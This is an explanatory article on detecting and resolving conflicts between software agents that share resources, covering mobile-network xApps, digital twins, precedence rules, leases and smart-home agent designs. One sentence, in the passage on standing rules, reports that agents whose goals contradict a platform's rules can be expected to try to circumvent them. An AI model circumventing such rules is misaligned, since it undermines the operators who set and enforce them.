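# Resolving conflicts between AI systems with different objectives, and recording what human arbiters decide

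## What a conflict between AI systems is, and the stages of resolving one

AI systems that share a machine, a network or a budget can each work correctly and still prevent one another from meeting their objectives. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, simulated a local electricity grid on which two programs control the same batteries and diesel generators. One program keeps down the cost of supplying electricity. It charges the batteries when power from the wider grid is cheap, then discharges them and runs the generators when the price rises above the day's average. The other program prepares for a power cut by keeping the batteries as full as it can and saving diesel. In cheap hours, both programs can charge the batteries. In an expensive evening hour, they conflict because one proposes to discharge a battery that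 the other proposes to charge.

Each program here is an agent: software that pursues an objective set by its owner and acts on something other than itself. An objective is the result that the owner wants from the software, such as low cost or full reserves. To compare possible actions, engineers often turn the objective into a utility, a number that says how well an outcome serves one agent's objective. For the power-cut agent, Poudel and colleagues add up the output of the diesel generators and the batteries and count charging as negative output:

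*J* = Σ *P*(diesel) + Σ *P*(battery)

The agent minimizes *J*, so its utility is −*J*, and every kilowatt that a battery discharges lowers that utility. The cost agent's formula multiplies the battery's output by the average grid price minus the current price. When the current price exceeds the average, this weight is negative, so discharging lowers the cost. The two agents therefore conflict over discharging a battery exactly when electricity costs more than average.

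Two agents are in conflict when their actions cannot all go ahead together or when no outcome satisfies both their objectives. An arbiter is the program or person with authority to settle the conflict. When a program cannot or should not settle a conflict, it can escalate it, which means passing it to an arbiter with more authority, usually a person, and waiting for the answer. An override is a human decision that replaces or changes what an automated system proposed or did, such as a grid operator cancelling the discharge because a storm is coming.

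### Five types of conflict

Telecommunications engineers have classified such conflicts in detail, because mobile and fixed networks already run many automatic control programs side by side. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, June 2026) sorts these conflicts into five types. It is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated around the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months at most, and this one expires on 12 December 2026. Two of its four authors work at Huawei, one at the University of Oulu and one at Viavi Solutions. The draft surveys existing methods, draws heavily on documents from the European standards body ETSI, and reports no experiments of its own.

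A hard contradiction is a pair of demands that no plan can satisfy together. In the standard example, one agent must keep the data rate of a mobile cell below 5 megabits per second while another must keep it above 8. An arbiter can refuse one of the demands, send it back to its owner, or apply a precedence rule, which sets in advance whose action prevails.

In a soft contradiction, two demands pull against each other but may both be met. For example, one demand sets a minimum bandwidth and another a maximum cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but for a given pair of figures nobody can generally tell beforehand whether both will be met. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type in operation, and they include in it both contention for a limited resource, such as link capacity or computing time, and trade-offs between aims, such as radio coverage against energy use. Whether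 a contradiction is soft can depend on how owners state their demands. In the battery case, "charge now" and "discharge now" contradict each other flatly, but "keep costs low" and "keep reserves high" leave room for a setting in between, which Poudel and colleagues had their agents search for.

In an ordering conflict, two agents act on the same thing and the result depends on which goes first, or on whether they act at once. Databases have the same problem when two transactions change one record. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes the problem among agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Two requests for the same cell of a simulated space can each be valid on its own, but the simulation cannot grant both. If it grants requests in the order the agents respond, a change in that order can change which agent gets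 the cell, even though no agent has changed its plan. Rejecting every conflicting request removes the effect of order but may prevent useful activity.

Janz and colleagues use the term "impact-level conflicts" for cases where agents act on different things but their effects clash. For example, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving function elsewhere in the network cancels the improvement. They rate this type as the most difficult because the clash occurs only in the running network, so engineers can't find it by checking documents.

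An agent can also conflict with a standing rule, such as a setting that a technician entered by hand, a policy in a lower layer of the network, or a limit built into a device. There is no second agent to bargain with, so engineers can give either the agent or the rule precedence, or they can restate the rule as an objective and treat the clash as an ordinary conflict between two objectives. Such rules do not always hold without enforcement. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists attempts to circumvent a platform's rules among the behaviours to expect when an agent's goals contradict them.

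All five types concern software that acts. A program that only observes and reports enters a conflict indirectly, through the agents that rely on its reports. If two agents have different views of the same network, Janz and colleagues count that as a conflict only insofar as it leads them towards incompatible actions.

### Visible and emergent conflicts

Conflicts of these five types can also be divided into visible and emergent ones. A person or a checking program can find a visible conflict by reading the specifications, objectives and plans. Emergent conflicts can't be seen in the specifications and appear only when the agents run together. In *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, slides for a research meeting in Vienna, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) classified hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with standing rules as mostly visible, and soft contradictions and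 conflicts between effects as mostly emergent.

Janz and colleagues give a worked example of an emergent conflict in their draft. A mobile operator raises the capacity of a slice, a share of the network reserved for one service, in this case a service that needs very short delays. Four programs take part:

- One carries out the change itself.
- One recalculates routes and queues in the transport network, which takes seconds to minutes.
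- One redistributes radio capacity within a fraction of a second.
- One admits new user sessions up to the slice's quota.

The radio program has already taken capacity from a neighbouring slice, and the admission program is already letting in sessions at the higher quota, but the new queue settings have not yet taken effect. Until the slowest program catches up, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target and users at its edge get too little throughput. All four programs are correct, and checking each request separately would find nothing wrong, because the conflict is in their timing.

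Whether a conflict is visible or emergent matters more to a designer than its type. The type suggests how to settle a conflict once it is found, but whether it is visible or emergent determines which tools can find it. A checker that compares plans before anyone commits to them is enough for visible conflicts. For emergent ones, the designer needs ways to try out joint actions beforehand and measure their results afterwards. Two conflicts of the same type can differ in this respect. Suppose two agents draw on one budget. Addition exposes the conflict if their bids exceed the total, but not if the cost of each bid depends on traffic that the other agent's action will create. Even with excellent precedence rules, a system that runs no trials would settle only the first conflict, because it would not detect the second.

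Janz and colleagues go further and claim that emergent conflicts dominate live operation, but they give no counts to support this. The claim is plausible for mobile networks, where many control loops adjust connected equipment at different speeds. It may not hold for simpler cases, such as agents that only book meeting rooms. A system gains less from resource-intensive trials when more of its conflicts are visible.

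### The stages of resolution

Janz and colleagues argue that no single method can handle every conflict, so they recommend a fixed sequence. The first step is to limit what agents may propose, using permissions, prohibitions, priorities and divisions of resources to rule out unsafe or unauthorised actions before they are compared with others. In the mobile example, each slice would have guaranteed limits on delay and a cap on its radio capacity, and no program could propose a plan outside these limits.

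Within those limits, the system needs a method of decision. The authors choose it by type:

| Type of conflict | Usually appears | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | On inspection | Ruling by an arbiter; refusal and renegotiation; precedence |
| Soft: trade-off between aims | In operation | Combining utilities; negotiation; argumentation |
| Soft: contention for a resource | In operation | Markets; fixed shares; priority queues; constraint optimisation |
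| Ordering | On inspection | Checks before execution; sequencing; priority; constraint optimisation |
| Between effects | In operation | Trial on a simulated network; joint analysis and decision; assessment afterwards |
| With a standing rule | On inspection | Permissions and prohibitions; argumentation; restating the rule as an objective; precedence |

Combining utilities usually means choosing the joint action with the highest weighted sum of utilities. In argumentation, agents give reasons for and against each option, and a formal procedure determines which reasons defeat which. Argumentation suits decisions that someone will later have to defend. Constraint optimisation assigns a penalty to each violated requirement and searches for the set of actions with the lowest total penalty. Janz and colleagues based the pairings on their own judgement of fit, not on a direct comparison of the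 methods. They survey ten families of methods and advise starting with four: rulings by an arbiter, combined utilities, negotiation, and rules of permission and prohibition.

The next stage is to test the chosen action before applying it. The system runs the action on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the live network, and rejects it if it causes harm there. The test is only as reliable as the simulation is accurate, and engineers have to establish that accuracy for each twin. Testing also takes time, which a program that controls the radio network and reacts within a fraction of a second may not have.

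After commitment, the system checks the actual results. If they are bad, it returns to the last configuration known to work and calls an operator. Janz and colleagues treat this rollback as a safeguard for what the trial missed. They warn against using it as the main defence, because a wrong action affects real users until someone detects it. Rollback also restores only settings, so it cannot recover energy the battery has already discharged. When actions have such lasting effects, the system has to rely more on the earlier stages.

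The draft also requires that every resolution that changes the network be open to audit afterwards, and recommends human review wherever the consequences are operationally significant. It does not specify who the reviewer should be, how long the review may take or what the record should contain.

### From written policies to language-model agents

Research on these conflicts began with written policies for large computer systems. In *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, Moffett and Sloman (1994) distinguished policies that authorize an action from policies that cause someone to carry it out. An action needs both, and they can conflict. For example, a manager may have a duty to do something that another policy forbids. Moffett and Sloman observed that human managers deal with such conflicts through formal rules, intuition and informal negotiation, though not always well.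 An automated system can't rely on intuition or informal negotiation, and at worst an unhandled conflict makes it fail completely.

Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, described a tool that looks for overlaps between policies. They thought it neither possible nor desirable to prevent overlaps, many of which do no harm, so they used precedence between policies to discard the unimportant overlaps and leave a shorter list for a person to resolve. Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management*, addressed policy conflicts in systems whose automated management agents must change their behaviour without a shutdown. They made this possible by keeping the policies outside the agents' code.

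A program can detect many of these conflicts without understanding the policies involved. According to *Modality Conflicts*, a slide from Imperial College's computing department, it can find a potential clash between an obligation and a prohibition by comparing who acts, on what, and with which operation. Detecting other conflicts requires knowledge of the organisation. A companion slide, *Meta-Policies*, gives the example of one person who is allowed to both approve a payment and sign the cheque. Each permission is harmless alone, so the system needs a rule about which permissions may exist together.

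Researchers on software agents studied conflicts between objectives. In *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999) had agents exchange commitments, such as a promise to finish a task by a deadline or to leave a resource alone for a certain period. Each promise can disrupt the agent's own schedule and its earlier promises to others, so resolving a conflict between two agents can create a new one within either of them. Wagner and colleagues proposed that agents negotiate over the objectives themselves if no schedule works. In *Conflict Management for Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) studied what an agent should do when a human supervisor's own instructions conflict.

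Conflicts between automated functions became an everyday engineering problem in mobile networks. From about 2010 the standards body 3GPP developed self-organising networks, in which separate functions adjust coverage, load and handover (the transfer of a moving phone from one cell to the next). 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2018) defines functions as "in conflict" when several try to change the same or associated settings and one or more may miss their targets as a result. The associated settings can belong to a neighbouring cell, and the conflict can come from a change that is still taking effect, so the definition covers conflicts that a comparison of written policies would miss. The specification also includes early forms of the later stages of resolving a conflict. Operators can rank functions, weight their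 targets or temporarily block further changes to a setting. A function can return the network to its previous state after a bad result, and a lower-level manager that cannot resolve a conflict passes it to a higher one.

The same questions now arise for language-model agents, which take instructions in ordinary language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit priority rules for agents with overlapping roles, or a separate agent that only arbitrates, and warns that unsettled overlaps lead to contradictory outputs or endless loops. Poudel and colleagues point to a difficulty that the older policy tools did not face. Their agents may belong to different companies and negotiate without disclosing their objectives or private constraints. An arbiter can then see that two proposals for a battery clash, but must rely on the agents' own claims about how much each would lose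 by giving way.

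## Detecting a conflict before and after agents act

Much recent research on detecting conflicts concerns open radio access networks (O-RAN). A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. One vendor used to supply all of it and dealt with conflicts between its own control programs. In O-RAN the interfaces between the parts are public, so an operator can buy a load-balancing program from one company and an energy-saving program from another. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, calls such programs xApps if they adjust the network on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Each xApp is an agent that reads performance measures, such as download speed or the number of dropped calls, and changes parameters, such as transmission power. Its developer may not know which other xApps will run alongside it.

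The Alliance distinguishes three classes of conflict between xApps. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, give an example of each:

- **Direct:** two xApps set the same parameter differently. One assigns a phone to a cell, and another at once assigns it to a different cell. Only the later command has a lasting effect, and the first xApp may draw the wrong conclusion about what its own command achieved.
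- **Indirect:** two xApps set different parameters that affect the same aspect of the network. One changes the tilt of an antenna, and another changes the cell offset, a setting that makes phones favour one cell over its neighbour. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells. If each xApp reacts to the other, the boundary swings back and forth.
- **Implicit:** two xApps set different parameters for different purposes, and the link between them is hard to observe. One maximises service quality for a group of users while another minimises handovers, and each disturbs the other in ways that nobody foresaw.

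Under the five general types, most direct conflicts are hard contradictions or ordering conflicts, and most conflicts in the other two classes are conflicts between effects.

### Comparing requests before they take effect

Adamczyk and Kliks designed a checker that receives every xApp's command before it reaches the base stations. The checker stores the time of the command, the xApp that sent it, the phone or cell it concerns, the parameters it changes and how long the change should last. It then compares the command with all those still in effect. If two commands concern the same phone or cell and change the same parameter, the checker reports a direct conflict to another component, which decides what takes effect. The checker ignores the values in the commands, so two xApps that both request slightly more power trigger the same report as two that request opposite changes.

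To detect indirect conflicts, the checker first looks up the parameter's group. Antenna tilt and cell offset would share a group because both move the cell boundary, so a new tilt command conflicts with an offset command still in effect. The operator can write these groups by hand, take them from a standard or have the system learn them. These checks delay every command, and the controller may have only milliseconds for them.

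Adamczyk and Kliks simulated a city network of 19 base stations, 600 metres apart, with 380 moving users. One xApp adjusted the rules for handovers to prevent failed connections and needless transfers back and forth. The other changed cell offsets to move phones away from busy cells. They compared a network without conflict handling with two versions in which one of the xApps always took priority in a conflict.

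When the handover xApp prevailed, handovers fell by over 7%, but more calls failed to connect because the load-balancing xApp could no longer relieve crowded cells. When the load-balancing xApp prevailed, these blocked calls fell by over 7% and mean user satisfaction rose by 0.7%. But reliability fell, as more connections failed and phones changed cells more often. The simulation did not include implicit conflicts. It also measured network performance rather than the checker's accuracy, so it does not show how many conflicts the checker would miss or report wrongly.

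### Reading conflicts off a graph

The parameter groups are a simple map of what affects what. Later researchers draw such a map as a conflict graph, in which arrows link xApps, parameters and performance measures. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, use graphs with two xApps and three parameters. With everyday labels, such a graph could contain these arrows:

- from an energy-saving xApp to the on/off switch of a base station and to the share of radio capacity reserved for video, because it sets both
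- from a video xApp to the same capacity share and to the base station's transmission power
- from the switch to the transmission power, because a station that is off transmits nothing
- from the switch and from the power to coverage, the area in which phones can connect

Arrows from both xApps meet at the capacity share, so the two conflict directly over it. The arrow from the switch to the power shows what Brach del Prever and colleagues call a parameter conflict, because the energy-saving xApp can cancel the video xApp's power setting without changing the setting itself. Arrows from the switch and the power meet at coverage, so each xApp can change coverage through its own parameter, and the two conflict if they need different levels of coverage.

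If *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the sets of parameters that xApps A and B control, the xApps are in direct conflict over every parameter in *P*(A) ∩ *P*(B). They conflict over a performance measure if the graph has arrows to it from a parameter in *P*(A) and a different parameter in *P*(B). These conflicts are only potential, because the graph doesn't include the values the xApps will choose or when they will act.

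A conflict is implicit when its arrow is missing from the graph. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, describe an operator who believes that a performance measure depends on only two parameters. If the measure worsens when an xApp changes a third, the conflict is implicit. Once the operator adds the missing arrow, the same conflict becomes indirect. Whether a conflict is implicit or indirect therefore depends on what the operator knows. Wadud and colleagues also complain that researchers use the terms inconsistently, which makes it risky to compare conflict counts from different papers.

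Operators know some of the graph's arrows in advance, because an xApp must request access to the parameters it sets and the measures it reads. The arrows from parameters to measures are harder to find and can change with network conditions. Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, learn these arrows from data. Their program scores how strongly each parameter and measure are related, turns the relevant scores into arrows and searches the graph for conflicts. Earlier methods needed a person to choose the cutoff score for relevance. Santos and colleagues instead use sparsemax, a function that reduces weak scores to exactly zero.

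Their method eventually found every conflict without a false alarm, but only in artificial data covering four agents, seven parameters and four measures. They also trained it on the correct list of links between parameters and measures. An operator with such a list would hardly need the method, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on a live network where the links are unknown. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) instead describes an attempt to infer which parameters cause changes in which measures. This could help trace a conflict to its origin, but Santos and colleagues point out that it still relies on thresholds chosen by hand.

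### Profiling xApps before deployment

Two xApps can conflict on the graph and still cause little harm together. Brach del Prever and colleagues built PACIFISTA to estimate how severe a conflict would be before the operator deploys the xApps. It works in five steps:

1. It runs each xApp in a test environment under fixed conditions, such as a given number of phones and amount of traffic, and records the xApp's settings and the network's performance.
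2. It turns the records into cumulative distributions. For each value *x*, the distribution *F*(*x*) gives the fraction of samples at or below *x*.
3. It measures how far apart the distributions of two xApps are. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two curves: *D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|. Another is based on the area between them. Both range from 0 to 1.
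4. It combines the distances for the performance measures that matter to the operator into a severity index, for example by averaging them.
5. It selects xApps for deployment in order of priority, leaving out any whose severity index with an already selected xApp exceeds the operator's tolerance.

PACIFISTA uses two distances because one of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, measures only the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and soon reaches its maximum of 1. In one comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between an xApp's settings and those of two others were 0.98 and 1.00, so the two conflicts looked nearly equal. The area-based distances were 0.49 and 0.81, which showed that the second conflict was much more severe.

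The researchers tested PACIFISTA on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, using a model of part of Rome with one base station and six user devices. The devices belonged to three slices: one for broadband, one for services that can't tolerate long delays, and one for large numbers of simple machines. Five basic xApps divided 50 blocks of radio spectrum among the slices, each picking a random allocation near its own targets every quarter of a second.

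When two xApps with similar targets ran together, the broadband slice's throughput was 16.4% lower than with one of them alone, and the pair's severity index was 0.21. For the pair with the most different targets, the loss was 31.8% and the index was 0.59, though another comparison in the paper shows a loss of about half for that pair. The spectrum allocation also swung more widely as the targets became more different. With a severity tolerance of 0.25, an operator could run the reference xApp only with its closest match. A tolerance of 0.5 would allow two more xApps but still exclude the most different one.

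The same pairs barely conflicted over the short-delay slice, where the severity index never exceeded 0.02. That slice carried so little traffic that even a small allocation was enough. An operator who blocked every direct conflict would therefore also block combinations that don't harm users.

PACIFISTA can miss conflicts because it usually compares xApps that ran separately. Two xApps with identical distributions receive a severity index of zero, even if they would react to each other and make a parameter swing back and forth. PACIFISTA can also test several xApps together as if they were one, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave the effect of xApps acting at different times to future work, and they have no model yet that converts a severity index into an expected loss of performance.

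### Trials on a simulated network

Profiling happens before deployment, but during operation an operator can also test individual actions on a digital twin. Janz and colleagues suggest using the twin to reject harmful actions and to provide the figures for ranking the rest.

COMIX tries out each xApp's proposed setting on a digital twin and scores the result, for instance by throughput or power use. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) doubt that this is practical for every action. They object to the delay and the dependence on the twin's accuracy, and question why an operator would still need trained xApps if a twin evaluated all their choices. The delay matters less for a change that happens only once an hour.

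A digital twin can be inaccurate however fast it runs. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, ran the same control program in simulation and on a small 5G network with five ordinary smartphones. In simulation, the load rose and fell smoothly, and the program adjusted capacity in clean steps. On the real network, the load jumped by tens of percentage points from one cycle to the next. A twin with overly smooth traffic would miss conflicts that appear only during such jumps. A twin can also become less accurate as the network changes. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) takes the twin's accuracy into account when resolving direct conflicts.

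### Measuring after the change

Conflicts that pass all these checks show up only in the network's performance. In the framework of Adamczyk and Kliks, a monitor watches for a drop in performance, and the system looks up which parameters changed shortly before. It adds one to a counter for each suspect command and reports an implicit conflict when a counter passes a threshold. The threshold prevents a single coincidence from causing a report, but users may experience several drops before the system reports anything.

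Wadud and colleagues classify a conflict as soon as a performance measure misses its target. Their program finds the last parameter change and applies these rules in order:

- If the xApp that made the change is also the one responsible for the measure, there is no conflict.
- If another xApp made the change and both control that parameter, the conflict is direct.
- If the parameter belongs to the group known to affect the measure, the conflict is indirect.
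- In all other cases, the conflict is implicit.

The program took about half a millisecond and classified every conflict correctly in a simulated model with five xApps. On a live network, the last rule could cause false alarms. If a crowd leaving a stadium overloads a cell just after an xApp has changed an unrelated setting, the rules report an implicit conflict where none exists.

More recent systems keep the same basic design. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) also starts from a missed target and the latest parameter change, but can use a trained classifier instead of fixed rules. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) combines a catalogue of known links with timestamped records of changed parameters and missed targets. It classifies a conflict as implicit when an observed effect is not in the catalogue.

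### Four correct programs at different speeds

Delayed effects are difficult for all these methods. In Janz and colleagues' example of four programs responding to an increase in a slice's capacity, suppose that the transport network takes 30 seconds to adapt. Events could then unfold like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One program starts the change and raises the slice's quota. |
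| Within 1 second | The radio program takes capacity from a neighbouring slice. |
| 1 to 30 seconds | The admission program lets in sessions up to the new quota, but the transport network still uses its old queue settings. The neighbouring slice misses its delay target. |
| After 30 seconds | The new queue settings take effect, and the neighbouring slice may recover. |

Comparing requests would not reveal the conflict, because the programs set different parameters. Profiling each program separately would also miss it, because no single program causes it. A graph could flag an indirect conflict if it contained arrows from radio capacity, queue settings and admissions to the neighbouring slice's delay. But it would also flag a harmless sequence in which the admission program waits for the new queue settings.

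A digital twin would find the conflict only if it simulated the 30-second transition, because the plan would look safe in its final state. Measurement would detect the missed delay target, but a rule that attributes the problem to the latest change would probably identify the radio or admission program as the cause. The slow queue update contributes just as much and may not be in the change log yet.

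Janz and colleagues recommend choosing a single plan for the capacity change and the admissions, then testing it on a twin. Such a plan could keep admissions at the old quota until the new queue settings take effect. The operator would then avoid the conflict without changing any program's objective, but users would wait slightly longer for the extra capacity.

### False alarms and unknown programs

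The experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that conflict counts are hard to interpret, even on real equipment. One xApp gave each of three slices at most 39% of the radio capacity, while another guaranteed 40% to one phone in each slice. Every guarantee therefore exceeded its slice's share, and the three guarantees totaled 120% of capacity. In a 17-minute run, the detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 implicit ones.

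The researchers built the direct and indirect conflicts into the experiment, and these conflicts occurred every time the second xApp acted. The experiment included no case in which the detector should have reported nothing, so the counts don't show how often it raises false alarms. Brach del Prever and colleagues would not class the 147 conflicts as direct, because a slice's share and a phone's guarantee are different parameters.

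For the 11 implicit conflicts, the detector looked for a slice whose target share changed at least four times within a short period. Sinha and colleagues warn that variable traffic alone could have caused these changes. The detector also counted commands that never took effect, because it logged requests before the base station rejected them. The base station rejected about 5% of the commands for individual phones because the phones had reconnected under new identifiers. It also did not strictly enforce the slices' shares. In a longer sample, slices exceeded their shares 39% of the time, so a request that seemed impossible may have caused no problem in practice. The researchers did not measure the effect on users.

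Detecting conflicts is harder still when the operator does not know what a program does. PACIFISTA relies on the developer to list the parameters that an xApp controls, so if the developer omits one, the graph lacks an arrow. Conflicting agents may also run on different controllers. Adamczyk and Kliks note that two controllers for neighbouring areas can send a phone back and forth between their cells. To detect this, each controller needs information about the commands in effect on the other, which Adamczyk and Kliks propose exchanging through a higher-level controller.

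Even with a complete list of parameters, an operator may have no records of a new combination of xApps running together. *ZODIAC* (2026) learns from each xApp's separate behaviour and infers the conditions under which several would conflict. The operator can then recreate those conditions in a simulator or on test equipment before deployment. This narrows what to test, but the operator still needs an accurate simulation to check whether a predicted conflict is real.

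## Precedence rules, locks and permissions

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to decide it in advance with a precedence rule, so that a program only has to look up the answer. Janz and colleagues rate this approach as dependable and transparent, and consider it suitable when a program can find the conflict by inspection and the operator can defend the ranking.

### Rules about who prevails

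Three precedence rules are common. Under fixed priority, the operator ranks the agents, and the higher-ranked one wins. Under "the more specific rule wins", a rule about one agent or device overrides a rule about all of them. Under "prohibition beats permission", the system refuses any action that one rule allows and another forbids.

These rules can resolve the same conflict differently. Suppose no agent in a house may unlock the front door at night, but the fire agent may unlock it when a smoke detector sounds. When the detector sounds at 2 a.m., the fire agent may unlock the door if the more specific rule wins, but not if prohibitions override permissions. Under fixed priority, the outcome depends on whether the operator ranked the fire agent above the security agent.

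Letting prohibitions override permissions makes sense where a wrong action does more harm than a wrong refusal, because a careless permission can't undo a ban. The operator must then write every exception into the ban, however. Letting the more specific rule win allows the operator to write exceptions as separate rules, but it doesn't rank every pair of rules. "No agent may change the bedroom heater" is more specific about the device, while "the climate agent may change any heater" is more specific about the agent. The system needs a second rule for such ties, which could be that prohibitions win.

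Fixed priority always gives an answer if no two agents share a rank, but it ignores how much each agent would lose. If the power-cut agent outranks the cost agent, it can block a very profitable discharge to keep the battery at 100% instead of 99%. In Adamczyk and Kliks's simulation, the network did worse on something that one xApp protected whenever the other took priority. Janz and colleagues add that priority does not scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a single ranking can't place the climate agent above the energy agent in winter and below it in summer.

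An operator can also rank requests by origin. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home in which a root agent directs other language-model agents that control lights, speakers and a television. In one demonstration, a resident asked for a work-from-home setting, and soon afterwards a scheduled evening routine proposed dimming the lights to 20%. The root agent checked the history of requests and kept the resident's setting, on the grounds that a schedule should not displace an explicit request. It detected and resolved the conflict correctly in all five trials.

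### Locks, leases and quotas

Locks, leases and quotas prevent conflicts by controlling access to a resource. A lock gives one agent exclusive use until the agent releases it. While the cost agent holds the lock on a battery, the power-cut agent has to wait, so their commands can't interleave. But if the cost agent crashes before releasing the lock, the power-cut agent may wait forever.

A lease is a lock that expires, so if the agent holding it crashes, other agents wait only until it runs out. The operator has to make the lease long enough for the agent to finish its task, but not so long that others wait too long after a crash. An agent may also freeze, resume after its lease has expired and send a command anyway. To block such commands, something between the agent and the resource must check the lease each time the agent acts.

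HearthNet has such a check. Before any agent can change a device, the root agent must issue a lease that names:

- the agent, the device and the permitted operation, with limits such as a maximum volume
- the version of the home's recorded state on which the approval rests
- the version of the permission policy that the root agent applied
- the expiry time and the reason for the approval

Each device sits behind an adapter, a simple program that rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired, too narrow or tied to an outdated state. Zhan and colleagues tested this by restarting a crashed agent and having it repeat an old command. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, and it refused no valid command. In 95% of cases, checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A complete request took a median of 8 seconds, mostly because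 of the language models. The evidence comes from a single home setup with four agents and about ten devices.

A quota limits how much of a resource each agent may use, so several agents can work at once. Operators set quotas on disk space, radio capacity or the number of simultaneous requests to a service. Fixed quotas waste capacity when one agent is idle and another needs more than its share. The quotas' total also must not exceed the available capacity, and something has to enforce them. Neither condition held in the 5G experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

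### Deadlock, starvation and priority inversion

Locks and priorities can stop agents from making progress. In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another needs. Suppose two agents each need both the battery and the generator for a test. One locks the battery and waits for the generator, while the other locks the generator and waits for the battery, so neither can continue. The operator can prevent this by requiring every agent to lock the battery first. Leases end a deadlock, but the agents may get stuck again if both retry at the same moment.

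Starvation means that an agent waits indefinitely because others keep going ahead of it. If a car charger has the lowest priority on a circuit, and the heater, oven and dryer take turns drawing power all night, the car is still uncharged in the morning. The system can gradually raise the charger's priority as it waits, or reserve a small quota for it.

In priority inversion, a high-priority agent waits for one that it outranks. For example, a low-priority cleanup agent locks a database that a high-priority alarm agent needs to write to. A medium-priority video agent then takes all the processor time. The cleanup agent can't finish and release its lock, so the alarm agent has to wait for the video agent. The usual remedy is to give the cleanup agent the alarm agent's priority until it releases the lock.

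### S5-SHB: four rules in sequence

*S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) combines several methods in a smart-home design. Seven language-model agents read the same sensor data every 20 seconds and propose commands, each for its own domain. Their priorities are fixed numbers: safety 1.0, health 0.9, security 0.8, privacy 0.7, energy 0.6, climate 0.5 and maintenance 0.4. Three more agents detect anomalies, interpret residents' spoken or written commands, and arbitrate.

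The system detects a conflict when two agents send different commands to the same device. It would therefore miss a conflict between effects, such as one agent opening a window while another turns up the heating. Once it has found a conflict, it goes through up to four stages:

1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses between the commands. It receives the sensor data, the residents' preferences, and the agents' priorities and past scores.
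3. If the language model fails, the agent with the higher score wins.
4. If no score is available either, the agent with the higher priority wins.

The first stage is easy to justify in a real fire, but it also gives priority to the safety agent's mistakes. This agent is a language model, and its remit includes door locks. If it misreads a sensor and orders the front door unlocked, the security agent can't stop it, and residents can't change its rank. As another safeguard in emergencies, a fixed rule below the level of the agents reacts to smoke and gas readings above set thresholds without waiting for a language model.

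The score in the third stage combines an agent's record with its priority:

*S* = 0.6 × acceptance × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

Suppose agent A has an acceptance rate of 0.9, a conflict rate of 0.2 and a priority of 0.5. Agent B has 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8. Their scores are:

- A: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.486 + 0.200 = 0.686
- B: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.399 + 0.320 = 0.719

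B wins because of its higher priority, although A has the better record.

Rangila and colleagues do not define who or what accepts a decision, so it is unclear what the score rewards. If residents accept or reject commands, the acceptance rate measures whether an agent serves them well. If acceptance means passing the system's technical checks, the rate shows little more than that commands arrive with a valid signature. If it means winning earlier conflicts, agents that have won before score higher, which helps them win again.

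In the tests, the system accepted 99–100% of decisions, so acceptance hardly distinguished the agents. With an acceptance rate of 1 for everyone, the formula reduces to:

*S* = 0.6 − 0.3 × conflict rate + 0.4 × priority

A lower-priority agent can then win only if its conflict rate is lower by more than four-thirds of the gap in priority. The climate agent needs a conflict rate more than 13 percentage points below the energy agent's to beat it, and the maintenance agent needs one more than 66 points below the health agent's. In practice, the score would mostly reproduce the priority list. Being in conflicts also lowers an agent's score, whether or not the agent was right. A privacy agent that rarely acts except to switch off cameras could have a high conflict rate simply because it does its job.

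Residents can adjust these priorities for four agents with two sliders. One sets the balance between comfort and energy saving, and the other sets the balance between security and privacy. Nine settings, including the safety agent's top priority, are locked.

Rangila and colleagues report that the system resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decisions. Both results follow from the design, because the first stage always favours the safety agent and the last always picks a winner when priorities differ. The tests do not show whether the winning commands were good for the residents. Rangila and colleagues also do not report how many conflicts occurred or how many each stage settled. They tested the agents with 16 simulated devices, and their paper has not passed peer review.

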